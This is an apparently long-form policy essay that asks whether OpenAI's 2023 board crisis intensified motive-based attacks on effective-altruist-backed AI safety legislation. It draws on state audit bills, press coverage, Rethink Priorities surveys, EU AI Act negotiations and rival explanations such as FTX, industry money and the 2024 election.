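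The Illinois audits are close to what Hendrycks described in 2024. An auditor checks whether a company follows the safety framework it wrote itself. SB 1047 would have tied the audit to a legal duty to avoid unreasonable risk, so a developer could have had to meet a much harder standard than following its own plan. Illinois's lighter standard helps explain how OpenAI could oppose California's bill and support Illinois's without greatly changing its views on safety.

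The laboratories' support can also deepen suspicion. Large companies can afford auditors, and they may prefer consistent rules across states to unpredictable ones. The revenue threshold protects most start-ups, but the cost would be harder on a competitor just above it than on OpenAI. The evidence for regulatory capture was therefore somewhat better in Illinois than in California, where the biggest companies were mostly opposed. Yet the accusation was much more prominent in California, so how often critics made it had little to do with how much the leading companies liked the bill.

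In September 2026 Newsom signed two more bills on outside checks. SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, argued that California had to act because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

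The independence standards address the reasonable part of the complaint against Hendrycks. An auditor with a financial interest in the outcome is a problem whether or not he is an effective altruist, and a rule about such interests also applies to auditors the press hasn't covered. A legislator who worried about Gray Swan in 2024 could have asked for such a rule while keeping the audits.

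## Was the board crisis the cause, or did other things change the reception?

The turning-point claim is that the board crisis itself made motive-based objections to AI safety proposals more common or more effective. Most of the attacks on the backers of AI safety measures, in Washington and in California, came after OpenAI's board fired Altman, but the timing alone is not enough to establish that the firing caused them.

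If the claim is true, critics should have objected to motives more often after November 2023, and should have cited the firing when they did. The effect should also have been largest among people who knew most about the crisis. Critics in the federal disputes almost never mentioned the firing, which counts against the claim. It is harder to establish whether they objected to motives more often, because no published study seems to have separated the effects of the crisis from those of other events at the time.

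### The case against effective altruists before the firing

Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* on 13 October 2023, five weeks before the firing. In it, critics of Open Philanthropy's fellowships made nearly every charge that later became familiar. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on laws that mattered to their funder. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, suspected an attempt to hide where the money came from.

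Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that licences for AI developers would entrench OpenAI and Anthropic, a form of regulatory capture. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said the talk of catastrophe bordered on "fearmongering". David Sacks used the same word about Anthropic two years later.

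Critics could also point to some real secrecy. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND emailed several policy groups a plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off "the public internet". RAND said this was because the plan was not yet final.

The defence also predated the firing. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, told Politico that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller ones. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from his Anthropic shares into philanthropy. Jack Clark of Anthropic had already written in June that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". The Politico article also mentioned Adam D'Angelo's seat on Asana's board, which Semafor brought up after the firing.

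Some of the criticism is older than the collapse of FTX. A few weeks before the collapse, MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) reported that criticism of the movement was intensifying as it grew richer and turned its attention to the far future.

Later critics kept using the October 2023 material. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Stretton's remark about the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress", which he made to Politico before the board fired Altman. It also repeats Politico's description of RAND's Jason Matheny as a "luminary" of effective altruism. A journalist could have written almost the same article without the board crisis.

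A simple count would still probably show more motive-based objections after November 2023 than before, because Biden's executive order, the AI Safety Institute and SB 1047 gave critics much more to object to, and people rarely investigate a bill's backers before the bill is proposed.

The people making the accusation did change. The critics in Politico's October article mostly wanted Congress to do more about bias, misinformation and privacy, and thought effective altruists were distracting it. Valerie Foushee, a Democratic congresswoman, made a similar complaint at a House hearing that month, calling existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction", according to *DC vs. Silicon Valley*. By 2025 the most prominent critics were people like Sacks, who wanted fewer rules. The crisis may have contributed to this change, since it led investors such as Vinod Khosla to attack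 effective altruism in public. But Khosla objected to losing a founder, and he did not oppose any particular safety measure.

### What surveys have measured

Most of the available figures come from Rethink Priorities, a think tank with links to effective altruism and an interest in the movement's reputation. Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* reported that the think tank had received $2.7 million from Open Philanthropy in a year to study AI governance. Its main finding, that almost nobody in the United States knows what effective altruism is, is hardly flattering to the movement, though.

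The researchers ask people which terms they have heard of, then ask those who pick effective altruism and say they understand it to explain it. People pass the strictest check if their explanation clearly mentions one of the movement's central ideas, someone associated with it, or a scandal. The check matters because people claim to know terms they don't. In the 2024 survey, 8 percent said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up.

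| Survey of US adults | Claimed to have heard of effective altruism | Passed the strictest check |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 2.6% |
| Early October 2023 | About 16% | About 1% |
| July to September 2024 | 12% | Under 1% |
| February to April 2025 | 12% | About 1% |

Rethink Priorities surveyed 6,130 people in 2022, 4,890 in 2024 and about 5,600 in 2025. Differences of about a percentage point mean little when so few people understand the term, but there is no sign that more Americans understood it after the crisis than six weeks before. According to *Pulse 2024*, the report on the 2024 survey, the collapse of FTX had not reliably raised awareness either.

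The surveys provide less evidence about whether the crisis made people dislike the movement. Among the 39 people who passed the strictest check in 2024, 51 percent felt positively about effective altruism and 38 percent negatively. With so few people, the margin of error on the 51 percent is at least 16 points in either direction, so the firing could have had a large effect on informed opinion without showing up in this survey.

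All nine people who mentioned FTX when they explained effective altruism disliked the movement, and they made up more than half of those with a negative view. The researchers reported no similar group who mentioned OpenAI's board, though they may not have counted one. The researchers had themselves partly accepted the EA interpretation of the crisis, since they classed OpenAI as an organisation related to effective altruism in part because some of its board members were "reportedly motivated by EA principles".

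Among people who had never heard of the movement, the share who responded positively to a short description of it fell slightly between the two later surveys, from 64 percent in 2024 to 57 percent in early 2025. The fall was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less education. The board crisis is a poor explanation, because it happened before both surveys and these people did not know of the movement that supposedly caused it.

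Public support for regulating AI does not seem to have suffered. *Pulse*, Rethink Priorities' full report on its 2024 survey, found that worry about AI had grown since 2023, although 60 percent of people still reported fairly low daily worry. Of three views about AI development, people agreed most that AI could seriously endanger humanity and needed research, oversight, regulation or even a pause. They tended to disagree with developing it as fast as possible. Republicans and Democrats rated AI risk as similarly important, whereas Democrats rated the importance of climate change at 8.7 on average and Republicans at 5.8.

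Effective altruists were slightly less satisfied with their community after the crisis than they had been a year earlier. *Updates on Community Health Survey Results* (Moss, Elsey and Sleegers, 2024) reported average satisfaction of 6.77 out of 10 in December 2023 and January 2024, down from 6.99 shortly after FTX collapsed. The survey also found that members were still worried about the movement's leadership and its response to FTX.

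None of these surveys covers the people who matter most to the turning-point claim. Congressional staff, state legislators and technology lobbyists are far more likely than other Americans to know about effective altruism and OpenAI's old board. *Pulse 2024* estimated from other work that awareness of effective altruism might average over 10 percent at elite American universities, and expressed interest in surveying policy professionals if funding were available. If the crisis changed minds, it probably did so in a group too small for a national poll to detect.

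### How a study could isolate the crisis

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines six Senate hearings on AI oversight held in 2023 and 2024. It lists the 21 witnesses, then groups about 15 hours of testimony by theme to show which ideas about AI kept coming up. The study is about industry influence and does not count attacks on motives, but its method would suit that purpose and is the nearest existing model for it.

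Those six hearings would not be enough, however, because their subjects changed. The early ones were about general rules for AI, while later ones covered journalism and election deepfakes, which effective altruist groups are not known for. A fall in attacks on those groups might only reflect that change.

A better test would use hearing transcripts, lawmakers' letters and opinion articles from 2022 to 2025. Two people, working separately and without seeing the dates, would label each objection to a proposal as about content, procedure or motive. For objections about motive, they would also record the evidence offered, such as a grant, a job at an AI company, FTX or the OpenAI firing. The test would measure the share of objections that concerned motives rather than the total, because the total rose with the number of bills.

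The researchers would also need a comparison group of proposals that effective altruists had not backed. Suppose, with invented figures, that the share of objections based on motives rose from 20 to 35 percent for proposals with effective altruist backing, and from 10 to 15 percent for the others. The increase was 15 percentage points in the first group and 5 in the second, a difference of 10. Subtracting the second increase from the first would remove the effect of a general rise in distrust, which should have affected both groups.

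It still would not show that the firing caused the 10 points. Politico published its article on the fellowships five weeks before the crisis and its article on RAND about four weeks after. Both were specifically about effective altruists. Congress holds too few hearings on AI for anyone to compare such short periods, although there might be enough opinion articles and social media posts to do so.

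An experiment would avoid the problem of timing. Researchers could give legislative staff the same bill and vary only what they read about its supporters. Some would read nothing about the supporters, some would read that Open Philanthropy had funded them, and others would also read about Altman's firing or about FTX. If reading about the firing lowered support for the bill more than reading about the funding alone, suspicion based on the crisis would be at least a real possibility. The experiment could not show how often staff thought about OpenAI's board when they judged a bill in 2024.

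### Europe and the AI Act

Some European politicians responded to the crisis by asking for stronger rules. When OpenAI's board fired Altman, the European Union was negotiating the final text of its AI Act, a law that would require some companies to assess the risks of their systems and give data to regulators. The hardest remaining question was how to handle foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies like OpenAI build and others adapt. France, Germany and Italy wanted the developers of these models to regulate themselves, and the European Parliament's negotiators had walked out of a meeting over the issue in mid-November, according to Silicon UK's *Sam Altman Ouster Adds Fuel To EU AI Regulation Debate*.

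Brando Benifei, one of the two members leading the negotiations for the European Parliament, took the firing as proof that his side was right. "We cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders", he said in Reuters' *OpenAI CEO's ouster brings EU regulatory debate into focus* (2023), and he called for transparent, enforceable rules. Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch minister for digitalisation, drew the same conclusion from the lack of transparency at OpenAI and the world's dependence on a few companies. Gary Marcus, an AI expert at New York University, urged the EU not to gut the AI Act, arguing that companies with such conflicted internal governance could not be trusted to regulate themselves.

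Their argument is strong because it does not depend on why the directors fired Altman. OpenAI had gone unusually far to let a board put the public interest ahead of profit. Either the directors were right to fire him, and investors and staff had defeated the one body meant to restrain the company, or they were wrong, and four unelected people had nearly destroyed one of the most important AI companies without explaining themselves. A legislator could believe either account, or not know which was true, and still conclude that governments should set the rules.

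CEPA, a think tank that works on US-European relations, suggested that the crisis might derail the French, German and Italian effort. It imagined a negotiator saying, "Look, even the Open AI board shares our fears." This negotiator accepts the EA reading, or something close to it, and uses it to argue for regulation. In the United States, people who believed that the directors had acted out of fear of AI usually thought the crisis discredited that fear.

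Benifei was not an ally of people worried about extinction. In July 2023 he told Fortune that "reality is about what happens today, not apocalyptic scenarios" (Vanham and Gordon, 2023, *EU's new A.I. regulation looks past 'existential risks'*). Four months later he was using the crisis to argue for binding rules on the most powerful models, which many of those people also wanted. This was easy for him because his argument was about how companies behave, and people could accept it without sharing the directors' supposed beliefs.

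The crisis does not seem to have changed many minds in Europe, though. Benifei already wanted binding rules. France, Germany and Italy still asked for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" in a joint paper on Monday 20 November, the day most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. The French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, responded to the firing by announcing that Altman and his team were welcome in France. The EU eventually imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, but the Parliament had demanded them before the firing, so the outcome is weak evidence that the crisis helped.

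Europe still fits poorly with the claim that the crisis was a turning point. The AI Act's negotiators followed the news from OpenAI closely, so if knowing about the crisis were enough to make someone suspicious of safety rules, they should have become more suspicious. Those quoted at the time either cited the crisis in support of such rules or carried on as before.

Events in California fit the claim better. People around Silicon Valley presumably knew the most about the crisis, and opponents of SB 1047 attacked effective altruists more openly than anyone had in Washington. But the companies the bill would have regulated were also in California. They and their investors had strong reasons to oppose it, and the critics focused on the sponsors' funding and Dan Hendrycks's company.

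### Other causes

The FTX scandal is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from the board crisis. A jury convicted Sam Bankman-Fried only about two weeks before the firing, so any increase in hostility at the end of 2023 could have been a reaction to his trial. In the 2025 survey, people who knew about both FTX and effective altruism gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 from those who had not heard of FTX. Rethink Priorities thought the scandal might explain part of the difference, but people who follow financial scandals may also be more sceptical of philanthropists in general.

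Politico's reporting on effective altruists in Washington could alone have produced a rise in articles after the firing. The October article was the first of a series that ran until the end of December. The events behind the later stories about RAND and NIST had begun before the firing, so those stories would probably have come out even if Altman had kept his job. Someone who counted articles by month would see a sharp increase in December and could easily attribute it to the firing.

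**Industry money** has a slower effect. In late 2023 the economist Robin Hanson told Politico that many people in technology disagreed with effective altruists but had no funding or organisations to answer them with. By 2025 technology investors were funding super PACs. Opponents with more money can commission more research into who backs a bill, whether or not a scandal has made the public suspicious.

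AI companies had also given people a reason to suspect regulatory capture. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), a paper from the same month as the crisis, explains that AI companies might lobby for rules that keep competitors out, such as limits on computing power or new safety standards. The chief executives of Google and OpenAI had recently asked for regulation. In Europe, Google, Microsoft and others had pushed for regulatory duties to fall on businesses that use general-purpose models rather than on the companies that make them. A legislator who knew this could reasonably doubt an AI company's motives for supporting a safety rule, even without knowing about the board crisis.

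The firing might also have contributed to some of the later opposition through industry money, if losing his board seat persuaded Greg Brockman to help fund Leading the Future. There is no evidence that it did, and OpenAI's business interests are enough to explain his donation.

The 2024 election changed which critics had power. Ted Cruz could do little more than ask questions in 2024, but Sacks and Pete Hegseth later held office. Suspicion would therefore have had a much larger measured effect on policy after the election, even if Republicans had been equally suspicious before it.

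Surveys offer some support for this explanation. Before the election, Republicans were already less likely than Democrats to view a description of effective altruism favourably, at 59 percent compared with 73 percent. In early 2025, the figures were 50 percent and 67 percent. Rethink Priorities found little change in how Americans rated different causes despite the political upheaval. The election seems to have mattered more because it brought different officials to power than because it changed what voters thought about AI.

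**Competition with China** gave people a reason to reject safety rules regardless of what they thought of effective altruists. In December 2023 Senator Mike Rounds said he was unwilling to put significant brakes on American AI companies while Chinese firms raced ahead. He took the risk of AI-assisted biological attacks seriously, saying it kept him up at night, but he thought losing to China was worse.

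*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that when officials equate leadership in AI with national security, they turn an ordinary choice about regulation, which could have several reasonable answers, into a question of national survival. Major AI companies adopted this language when the Trump administration asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that policies favouring "technological dynamism and open markets" would best serve the country's security. This kind of argument can defeat a safety proposal even if nobody questions its backers' sincerity. But if the proposal came from effective altruists, an observer might wrongly blame its failure on their reputation. The argument can also become an attack on motives if it makes supporters of regulation look disloyal.

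### A memorable example of an existing suspicion

A more modest version of the turning-point claim is that many people in technology and policy already distrusted effective altruists because of their money, their connections and FTX, and the firing gave them a vivid story to go with that distrust. A story about four directors nearly destroying an $86 billion company over a weekend is more exciting than one about a funder paying for policy fellows, and people can easily remember it even if they forget who the directors were.

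This would explain why Brian Armstrong, Khosla and others blamed effective altruism so quickly in November 2023, before they could have known the directors' reasons, and why the later accusations have so little to do with OpenAI. A lobbyist who came away from the crisis thinking effective altruists were reckless might read the next article about their grants less charitably, and would not need to cite the firing.

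This makes the view difficult to test, because its supporters can call the firing a memorable example when critics mention it and a silent influence when they don't. A reasonable test is whether critics cited the firing when they needed an example. VentureBeat and The Federalist both used Bankman-Fried as their example when they wrote about Paul Christiano. VentureBeat's later interviews about effective altruism and AI security showed deep concern about billionaires' money and the movement's growing influence in Washington, though some interviewees thought longer-term AI risks had a proper place in policy. Money was still the subject of suspicion in 2025, when the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* objected that Open Philanthropy and similar donors were funding the salaries of journalists who wrote about AI safety at Bloomberg, Time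 and other publications.

The damage to the word "safety" also has older causes. Roel Dobbe, who studies the safety of complex systems at Delft University of Technology, told Politico in December 2023 that he no longer wanted to describe his work as AI safety. "It's a tainted word now", he said, and he preferred "systems safety". Dobbe was the kind of moderate researcher a backlash might hurt, but he blamed effective altruists, whom he had first met at Berkeley ten years earlier and had since watched take over the discussion of AI safety. He did not mention OpenAI's board in the article.

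People who cited the crisis mostly used it to argue that companies' own arrangements could not be relied on, as Benifei, Jaan Tallinn and the AI company employees who supported SB 1047 all did. The crisis illustrated that argument well. For attacking effective altruists, FTX was a better example, because a jury had established what Sam Bankman-Fried did, while the OpenAI directors' reasons were still in dispute. Bankman-Fried was also at least as well known as Sam Altman. In early 2025, about 20 percent of American adults said they had heard of Bankman-Fried, and 18 percent said they had heard of Altman.
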